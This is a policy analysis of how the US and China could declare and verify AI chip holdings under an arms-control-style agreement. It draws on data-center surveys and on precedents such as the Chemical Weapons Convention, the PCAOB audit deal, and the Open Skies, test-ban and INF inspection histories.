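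The government has also retreated from collecting data through export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped exports of American chips to most countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that providers could get more chips by meeting security standards and strict reporting rules. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. A later draft rule would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

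On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed collecting more data about electricity through an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses, each taking about 8.7 hours. The notice does not list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer.

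According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the US federal energy regulator has approved a requirement that utilities enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a registry of large loads, and Congress passed an act on December 1 that adds computing sites to a regular electricity survey. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. Another bill, covered in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would combine public disclosure by data centers with limits on their tax breaks.

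This would give Washington a list of buildings to ask about, but not a chip count. The Commerce Department could easily start a count by writing to the five companies that hold most American-owned AI chips and to the handful of suppliers that sell them nearly all their chips. Counting the chips held by the many smaller owners and those in the government's own classified computers would take more work.

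### What Chinese ministries count

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) surveys computing centers through local governments. On January 6, 2025, Shanghai's industry commission issued a notice passing on the ministry's instructions for the 2024 survey (上海市经济信息化委, 2025). Companies had a week to register each center with more than 100 standard racks separately in a national online system.

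A standard rack in the notice draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the duty starts at 250 kilowatts of equipment, a quarter of the threshold in the proposed American energy survey.

| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Approximate H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's register of computing centers | 250 kilowatts | 50 to 140 | In use by January 2025 |
| US data center energy survey | 1 megawatt | 700 to 1,500 | Proposed |
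| US registry of large electricity users | 50 megawatts | 35,000 to 75,000 | Approved |
| Biden's cluster reports | 10^20 operations a second | 50,000 to 100,000 | Revoked |

The Chinese row uses Epoch's estimated chip-to-power ratios for Alibaba's Zhangbei site and the VNET campus. The American power figures use the ratio CoreWeave reported for 2024 and Parshall's for newer servers. All of these thresholds are too high for the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and would rely on governments to find existing chips through mandatory reporting, police work and intelligence.

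The Shanghai notice calls for companies to update their "indicators" but does not list them, so it does not show that the ministry knows how many accelerators each center has. Beijing is also building a more ambitious national network. An MIIT plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (an action plan for connecting computing power), aims to link the public computing resources of the country's leading providers by 2026 and public computing nationwide by 2028. A technical plan for the network, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, gives each connected resource a registered identifier and has a monitoring system draw live data from the machines, platforms and applications.

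If the plans succeed, officials could learn something about what connected chips are doing, which no American agency can do now. But the plans concern computing power that providers offer to others, and nothing in them suggests that they cover chips a company keeps for its own models, let alone the army's chips.

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has another reason to collect figures on data centers. In 2025 it began a nationwide assessment of them after local governments had built too many. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the NDRC would require new projects to have signed customers and a minimum rate of use, and to enforce that minimum it would have to collect figures on use.

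Beijing even publishes a national total for AI computing power. The National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s.

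Epoch, the source of the best-known outside estimate, attributes 1.1 million H100-equivalents to Chinese companies at the same date, or about 1.76 million with its median estimate of smuggled chips included. The official figure falls between the two. The comparison is rough because the official figure covers all chips in China, whoever owns them, and may include many older ones. Still, the Chinese government published a total about 45 percent higher than Epoch's estimate without smuggled chips, which does not fit the idea that it always understates its chip holdings.

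An official total can also be too high. Local governments wanted to show that they were building computing centers, and they had little reason to exclude machines that had never been switched on. Under an agreement, a country that had declared 100,000 chips it did not own could later acquire that many in secret. Declaring chips site by site would make this harder, because inspectors could notice empty racks.

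### Forcing companies to answer

American courts have long let agencies demand reports from companies. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that officials may check whether a corporation is obeying the law even if they have no particular suspicion of it. Companies also have no right to withhold records because the records would incriminate them. A law from Congress requiring chip reports would carry little constitutional risk as long as the government kept the reports confidential.

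Sending inspectors into buildings is harder. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner turned them away. But a judge can issue a warrant without evidence against the business if officials chose the business under a neutral plan. Random inspections of declared data centers would probably meet this test.

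Suppose instead that Beijing suspected an undeclared cluster in a warehouse in Ohio. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required officials to get a criminal warrant, supported by sworn evidence of probable cause, if an owner refused an inspection prompted by such a suspicion. Beijing's evidence might come from an informant or an intercepted call, and it would be reluctant to reveal either to an American magistrate. The large cloud companies could avoid the problem by consenting in advance, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts, but an owner who was hiding chips would not consent.

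Chinese officials face no comparable courts. The Statistics Law, as quoted in 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), a survey of the country's data holdings, requires companies to answer official surveys truthfully, completely and on time. To back up the law, officials can withhold licenses, land, electricity and access to state customers.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, notes that early attempts to inventory companies' data reportedly met resistance because firms want to protect what is commercially valuable. Companies may also resist declaring their chips, especially smuggled ones.

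Both countries also promise companies confidentiality in surveys, which could hinder declarations. China's Statistics Law forbids anyone to pass on survey returns that identify a company or to use them for anything but statistics. The American energy survey would run under a confidentiality law with much the same restriction. Neither government could forward its existing survey returns to the other, so each would need a separate reporting requirement for the agreement.

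### Who would sign the declaration

Someone has to sign a chip declaration on behalf of the whole country. The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the US and Chinese governments, where the people who understand advanced AI models lack power over policy and the people with that power cannot evaluate the models.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in Washington, but it tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading laboratories and has no regulatory power. The White House forced out the center's new director in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority but focus mainly on other work. Bessent manages the talks with Beijing using a small staff at the Treasury,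 which has never had a major role in AI.

China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in AI talks but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the bodies that matter, including MIIT, the NDRC, the internet regulator, the police and security ministries and the army. China's counterpart to the American center, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own. The Asia Society notes that the first official dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, did not outlast the change of US president, and attributes this mainly to generalists having run it.

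The analysis is about testing models, and it overstates the difficulty for chips. Counting accelerators takes auditors and engineers, and both governments have plenty of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran the mandatory AI survey of 2024, and China's MIIT runs the register of computing centers. Both agencies already collect their countries' industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

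The main obstacle is that neither Commerce nor MIIT can order its own country's armed forces or intelligence services to list their chips. China's army follows commercial technology through its own channels, and even on the civilian side, different vice premiers oversee MIIT and the NDRC. Officials in either ministry could vouch for the companies, but a declaration for the whole country would need the top leadership's signature. The agreement would have to require that signature or explicitly exclude military chips, which would give each side an obvious place to hide whatever it wanted.

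### Why the power to compel makes a declaration weaker

Beijing can order every company to report its chips, but the same power lets it order a company to leave some out. It can also tell the power utility to keep the secret and punish anyone who leaks it. If Beijing filed a seemingly complete and consistent declaration, the consistency would be weak evidence that the declaration was true, because the government could have ordered it whether or not chips were hidden.

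A consistent declaration is more reassuring when a cheating government would find it harder to produce one. Suppose Washington sees a 20 percent chance that Beijing is hiding a cluster, and an honest government would file a consistent declaration 95 percent of the time. If a cheating government could do so 90 percent of the time, a consistent declaration would lower Washington's estimate only to 19 percent. If leaks and stray records would contradict most false declarations, so that a cheating government succeeded only 30 percent of the time, the same declaration would lower the estimate to 7 percent.

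Beijing would therefore be more credible if it had less control over its companies, or if it let outsiders keep records that it could not edit. Cambricon's published production figures are somewhat useful to an American analyst because Shanghai's securities rules penalize false figures and investors with money at stake read them, although the state could still pressure everyone involved.

A state with little power to compel its companies may submit an incomplete or inaccurate declaration even if it is acting honestly. An American company could sue over a reporting rule and delay it for years, or submit careless figures, and Beijing could see the resulting gaps as deceit. The US government can also enforce silence about its classified cloud regions, since people who describe their work there face prison.

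In both countries, a declaration's credibility depends partly on how many people would have to stay silent if it were false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programs among the simplest ways to check compliance, and notes that their value depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A declaration commits a government to a specific statement that a single insider or photograph could later prove false.

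### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent because it holds governments accountable for private industry. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. The United States and China both joined in April 1997.

China declared its chemical industry before the United States did. Congress did not pass the law letting the government demand data from chemical companies until October 1998, and the Commerce Department took another year to write the rules. The US declaration arrived in 2000, about three years late. Strong legal protections for companies can make a country slower to declare even when it does not intend to cheat.

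The 1998 law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Other members complained that the United States had weakened the convention for itself.

Routine inspections have nevertheless worked for over two decades. In 2019, inspectors made 241 visits to the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection worldwide. At that rate, a plant chosen at random has about a 5 percent chance of a visit in a given year and a 40 percent chance over ten years, but inspectors go more often to plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. China has received several hundred inspections since 1997. The United States has usually received ten to twenty a year at its industrial sites.

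The US and Chinese governments still don't trust each other's assurances. In recent compliance reports, the State Department has declined to certify that China is meeting its chemical weapons obligations, citing research on toxins and on drugs that could be used as weapons. Chinese diplomats criticized the United States for years for missing the 2012 deadline to destroy its chemical weapons, which it finished destroying in 2023.

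Under the convention, a member can respond to suspicions like these by requesting a challenge inspection of any site at short notice, but no member did so in the first 25 years. The convention therefore has a good record of checking that declarations are correct, but almost no record of checking that they are complete. Large data centers would be easier to inspect than chemical plants in one respect, since there are far fewer of them, but the chips inside are much easier to move than a chemical plant.

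### Audits of Alibaba and others

A 2002 US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States. For well over a decade, Beijing refused to let the board's inspectors see the working papers of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets among other reasons.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that Chinese companies feared because it required regulators to ban trading in any company whose auditor had gone uninspected for three years in a row. By the summer of 2022, more than 150 companies were on the warning list, including Alibaba. On August 26, the two sides signed an agreement that let the Americans see complete working papers and choose which firms and audits to inspect.

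More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, Alibaba's auditor. News reports named Alibaba among the first companies selected. In December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time.

Beijing had said for years that this access was legally impossible, but it changed its position within about 20 months of the American law. Its secrecy laws evidently leave room for a deal when the leadership wants one. Access did not provide assurance, however, because the inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The papers showed that the auditors had often not done enough work to support their opinions.

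The precedent is weakest for the companies that matter most for chips. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Neither side said sensitive papers were the reason, but leaving meant that the inspectors could not examine the companies' future audits. Huawei has no American listing to lose, so Congress would need a different threat or reward.

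### Subsidies at the World Trade Organization

China's record of declaring subsidies is much worse. Members of the World Trade Organization must regularly notify the others of the subsidies they give. China joined in December 2001 but submitted its first notification in 2006. It reported no subsidies by provincial and local governments until 2016, even though these governments pay for a large part of China's industrial policy.

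World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a member report subsidies that another member has failed to declare. In 2011 the United States used this right to list nearly 200 Chinese programs. More notifications followed, but in 2024 WTO staff still found an overall lack of transparency in Chinese government support. The investment funds behind China's chip industry have long been part of the dispute.

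Washington can cite this as proof that Chinese declarations are worth little, but the system makes it easy for any member to underreport. Many other members file late or never, nobody inspects, and there is no penalty for missing a notification. Governments can also dispute whether a payment counts as a subsidy.

China performed much better where inspectors visited or where its companies risked losing access to American investors. A chip declaration could define its terms as clearly as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, since an accelerator is an object with a serial number. But Beijing either did not know or did not want to say what its provinces were spending on subsidies, and the same problem could affect a chip declaration because provinces and cities have also financed many of China's computing centers.

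### Chips in Malaysia and Finland

The examples so far involve states declaring chips on their own soil. Suppose instead that a Chinese company owns 40,000 H100-equivalents in Johor, southern Malaysia, and Google has 60,000 at its data center in Hamina, Finland. Either site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations within about two and a half months. The chip counts are invented, but both places have large data centers.

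One solution is for the host state to declare whatever is on its territory. The host controls the land, the power supply and the police, and it can let inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, which is possible because nearly every country belongs to it. An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Malaysia or Finland, so nobody would declare either site.

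The alternative is for the owner's state to declare the chips. Beijing can give orders to the Chinese parent company and Washington to Google, wherever the chips are. But neither can send inspectors into another country, and what each must declare depends heavily on how the agreement defines an owner. Commerce's proposed rule of 2024 covered companies organized under American law, "including foreign branches." A foreign subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate company organized under foreign law, and Google's site in Hamina belongs to a Finnish subsidiary, Tuike Finland. Commerce might have argued that Google still possessed the chips there, but a lawyer could have argued that it did not.

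| Rule for declaring | States bound | Johor | Hamina | Total declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | US and China | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host state | Malaysia and Finland as well | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| State of the parent company | US and China | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| State where the direct owner is registered, if that is a local subsidiary | US and China | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both host and parent's state | All four | 80,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |

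The true total is 100,000 in every row. Double counting is easier to fix than omission, because a secretariat that received serial numbers could match duplicate entries but would have no entry for a chip that nobody declared. Negotiators should therefore prefer rules that overlap, and a two-country agreement would have to start with declarations based on the parent company. Scher and colleagues propose a slower approach, a coalition led by Washington and Beijing that nearly every other state would eventually join.

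Declaring chips by parent company gives some Chinese firms a strong reason to hide their ownership. US export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips will go. A firm in Johor that looks Malaysian or Singaporean can buy hardware that its Chinese parent could not. A truthful entry in Beijing's declaration would expose the arrangement, though Beijing might not know about it.

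The host's records could help uncover such cases even if the host never joined. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to give 30 days' notice before they re-export or transship American AI chips, which creates a record only of chips that leave. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use to a common database every year. Neither source gives a chip count, and both governments would want something in return for sharing their data.

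Local law can also keep a state from getting information about chips its companies own abroad. A House amendment on tracking exported chips, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the Commerce Department to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict the movement of data, and to allow flexible approaches there. If American legislators expect this problem with chips that carry American security features, Beijing can expect at least as much difficulty getting information from a foreign data center it has no legal right to enter.

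Renting makes the problem worse. An American cloud company may own the chips in Johor and rent them all to a Chinese developer for three years. They belong in the American declaration by ownership, but they add to what China can train. If Washington declared them and Beijing did not, both declarations would be correct, but anyone comparing the totals would misjudge how much computing power each country can use.

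Biden's 2023 executive order tried to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models, including those who came through foreign resellers. That provision was revoked with the rest of the order. A declaration could serve the same purpose by recording, for each site, the owner, the ultimate parent and any tenant with more than a set share of the chips.

Even perfect ownership rules would leave out chips in transit. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 150,000 a week. If shipments took a week and each state declared only chips installed on December 31, a week's worth of chips would appear in neither country's declaration. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under a month.

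## Has unequal openness blocked arms control before?

Washington and Beijing would each want to check the other's declaration on site, which would mean admitting foreign inspectors to places that also hold secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about such access for decades. Congress and the press made much information about the American military public, while the Soviet government kept most information about its own military secret. This difference contributed to the failure of several negotiations, but in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that let each station inspectors at a missile plant in the other.

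### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could often save money by agreeing to stay equally strong with fewer weapons. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting the other side inspect anything it liked. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

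Coe and Vaynman describe a transparency–security trade-off in arms control. The inspecting state needs enough access to deter cheating, but the inspected state can't allow so much that its rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no inspection scheme can satisfy both states.

The first level depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, their condition for deterring a cheat is:

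[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The cheater can lose up to S if the program is exposed, whether by success or detection.

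Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 0.5 and λ is 10 percent. The other side then needs a 17 percent chance of detection in each period. If the program is twice as likely to succeed in each period, the required chance rises to 44 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a weapon that a state can build quickly needs much closer monitoring.

Sometimes a state can detect enough from outside that the trade-off never arises. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections because each ship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors.

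A generally open country can still have a lot to hide on a particular subject. Britain, a democracy with a free press, resisted those inspections. The Admiralty warned the cabinet that they might reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard." The United States worried that inspections would show Japan too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

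A refusal is also poor evidence of cheating. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and American officials concluded that it was hiding banned weapons. It had none by the time the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, because the office that concealed weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. If China turned inspectors away from a data center, the United States could easily make the same mistake.

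### Some technologies are easier to inspect than others

Daley combines this argument with later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies on two properties. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much access inspectors need. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and civilian industry, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

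| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections |
| Military and civilian uses hard to distinguish | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements that states can verify |

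A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accept this partly because inspecting the plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In biotechnology, civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart, and inspections can expose more unrelated information. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and is often in a building full of trade secrets.

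AI chips span more than one cell of the table. A large data center is about as easy to spot as a shipyard, but nobody can tell from outside what its chips are running. An agreement that counted chips would therefore involve a milder trade-off than one that monitored what they run.

### A two-way test

The trade-off suggests a simple, illustrative test. An agreement is possible only if each inspected state will tolerate at least as much access as the other side needs. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman similarly find that when two states can both arm, there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

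Suppose both governments measure access in short-notice inspections a year. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Beijing needs in the US | US tolerates | Washington needs in China | China tolerates | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The US is more open | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 | No, because of China |
| B. The US publishes even more | 5 | 20 | 30 | 15 | No, because of China |
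| C. China accepts more inspections | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | Yes, with unequal quotas |
| D. The size of US fleets raises Beijing's need | 25 | 20 | 30 | 35 | No, because of the US |

In case A, American openness means that Beijing needs only ten inspections, well within what Washington tolerates. Washington needs 30 in China, but Beijing tolerates only 15, so the more closed side decides the outcome. Case B shows that further American disclosure would not help. The shortfall in China would close only if China published more, American intelligence improved or Beijing tolerated more inspections.

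Case C works only if the two countries can have different inspection quotas. The United States needs at least 30 inspections in China, so under an equal quota it would have to accept at least 30 at home, but it tolerates only 20.

Case D reverses the usual argument. American openness makes verification easier for Beijing, but the much larger American chip fleets make a hidden cluster harder to rule out. Nobody has measured which effect is greater.

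### Open Skies, 1955

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Both countries would have had the same duties, but the United States stood to learn more from the exchange. Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from maps and newspapers, while American officials had few such sources on the Soviet Union.

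The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded at the buffet that evening, and the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the reaction as "100 percent negative." Khrushchev said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. This was a serious objection for a country that relied on secrecy, because confirmed locations are easier to target. In 1963 a paper for the US arms control agency likewise concluded that the main Soviet worry about inspections was military.

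By the two-way test, the closed side decided the outcome, because Washington wanted photographs of the whole country and Moscow would allow none. But the offer may not have been wholly serious. A week later Eisenhower told advisers that Khrushchev had also dismissed it as mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). *Eisenhower Presents His Open Skies Plan* recounts that Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would refuse and thought refusing would make them look like the obstacle. The plan also didn't limit any weapons, so Moscow would have given up secrecy for very little.

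The refusal did not protect Soviet secrets for long. American spy satellites began photographing the country in 1960.

### Three inspections or seven

The two governments came much closer to agreement on nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or under water, but they could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites.

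The number of inspections each side proposed changed a good deal. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, from 1963, shows the Soviet Union offering three a year in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies." It again offered two or three in December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already suggested two to four on-site inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure the negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for 12 to 20. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military installation, but thought the two sides could find an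 arrangement for that. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

Neither number was a technical minimum or maximum. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspections were unnecessary and that the offer was purely a concession. A Soviet official told the magazine editor Norman Cousins that Khrushchev had expected three inspections to satisfy Washington completely, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review*. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration was divided too. In March 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that better seismology had weakened the American case for inspections.

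As a rough illustration, suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. The four extra visits would help considerably, but even seven would fall far short of certainty. As Daley also argues, how much doubt to accept was a political choice.

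On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The American and British negotiators agreed to a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and under water, which needed no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The three governments signed it on August 5. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China within the communist movement.

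Unequal openness thus limited what the treaty covered but did not prevent an agreement. Negotiators could similarly limit an AI treaty to data centers large enough for satellites to find. Developers might then move their work to smaller sites, much as both superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground and continued them for more than 25 years.

### The missile plants of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites, so both sides needed inspections.

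In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere," and Moscow refused. Once agreement looked possible, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Skeptics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections entirely.

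By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had partly exchanged positions, and for a time the United States, the more open country, was refusing access. Coe and Vaynman quote the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, as offering to let inspectors inside missile plants, while the American plan would have kept them outside the gates. Some Soviet offers were probably bluffs, but internal Soviet papers from 1986 also discuss inspections of missile plants.

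The treaty settled on a narrower arrangement at the production plants. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country to keep a 24-hour watch on what came out. The Soviet plant was at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. The American one, in Magna, Utah, belonged to a private defense contractor, Hercules, which had made motors for one of the banned missiles. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, describe this method as treating a plant as a "black box" and checking only what enters or leaves.

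Votkinsk was a particular problem because it still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. Opening every canister would have revealed the SS-25's design. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without showing much else. The Soviets later complained that some images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

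Magna is a useful but limited precedent for inspecting American companies. Hercules depended on the Pentagon for business, so it had good reason to cooperate. Google and Amazon earn most of their money from other customers, some of whom would object to Chinese inspectors near their data.

### What changed between 1963 and 1987

Satellites reduced the access Washington needed to verify limits on some weapons. In 1964, it had proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want such inspections in their own plants either. Eight years later, the SALT I agreement limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves. Missile sites had also become easier to tell apart from space launch sites. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the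 same launch pads, but by 1972 most long-range missiles were in underground silos that no space program needed. The Soviet Union was still a closed society, but this mattered less because verifying the agreement did not require its help.

Mobile missiles made inspections necessary again, and by then Soviet leaders had become more willing to accept them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders had come to see inspections as more of an embarrassment to the army than a danger to the country, and they overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies."

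That distinction matters for China. If Beijing objects to inspections mainly to protect military secrets, better equipment and tighter rules might overcome its objections. If officials instead fear exposing idle computing centers, exaggerated figures or smuggled chips, the leadership would have to decide that an agreement was worth the embarrassment.

Coe and Vaynman treat these changes as evidence for the trade-off, because agreements became possible when it eased. But much of their account of Soviet thinking comes from memoirs, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting better relations with Washington. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are willing in principle to make a deal. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's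 *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after events such as a change of leadership can make arms control possible.

Gorbachev's arrival probably explains why Moscow was ready to negotiate seriously, but it does not explain why Washington withdrew its own demand for the right to inspect anywhere. That withdrawal fits the trade-off better.

Access can also end. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty and a later Open Skies Treaty among agreements that governments have abandoned.

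### Daley's feedback loop

Better monitoring should make agreements easier, as satellites did for SALT I. Daley argues that with AI it could also make them harder, in this way:

1. New software gets more out of the same monitoring data. It becomes better at detecting a forbidden training run, but also at working out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are.
2. The inspected state fears this and provides less data. It also has to consider what future software could extract from data the other side has stored.
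3. With less data, the inspecting state is less sure that its rival is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

To apply the two-way test, suppose Washington needs at least 20 inspections in China and Beijing will tolerate up to 22. New software then lets Washington manage with 15, but Beijing worries about what else the software could reveal and now tolerates only 12. An agreement is no longer possible, even though monitoring has improved.

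Part of this loop occurred in the nuclear test-ban talks. Scientists had shown that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, and opponents of a ban cited it as a reason to reject any agreement that could not rule it out.

The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk shows that better technology can also have the opposite effect. It gave inspectors the one measurement they needed and hid most of the rest, which made Moscow more willing to accept it. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants AI monitoring to have it too, so that the inspected state could verify what the monitoring system had collected, kept and passed on. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a determined government. The loop is also a prediction, since no two governments have yet tried to monitor each other's AI training.

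### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so any missile of that class that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation. Governments are not going to ban AI chips, which banks, hospitals and search engines also use. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work on identical machines. Monitoring the gates would also be less useful than it was at Votkinsk, because inspectors could count chips as they arrived and left, but a developer can send a trained model out over a network cable.

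AI also leaves much less time to react. Washington wanted seven inspections a year in 1963, which would be 52 days apart on average. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations between two inspections. An inspector who found a hidden missile could have it destroyed, but destroying a finished model may not remove it, because its developer can copy it within hours. Daley's reference case, in which each side gets advance warning of the other's large runs, would therefore require continuous monitoring of declared clusters.

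The technology could also outgrow a planned agreement while it is being negotiated. The INF negotiations took seven years, including a long break. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would grow about 600-fold in seven years.

Finally, the United States and China are much less equal in AI chips than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1987. Each superpower kept thousands of other nuclear weapons under the INF Treaty, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much. American companies own more than ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Beijing might see inspections as a way for Washington to find and exploit China's weaknesses, an argument it already makes about its smaller nuclear arsenal. Washington might see little reason to share information with a rival so far behind, especially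 if it expected its lead to last.

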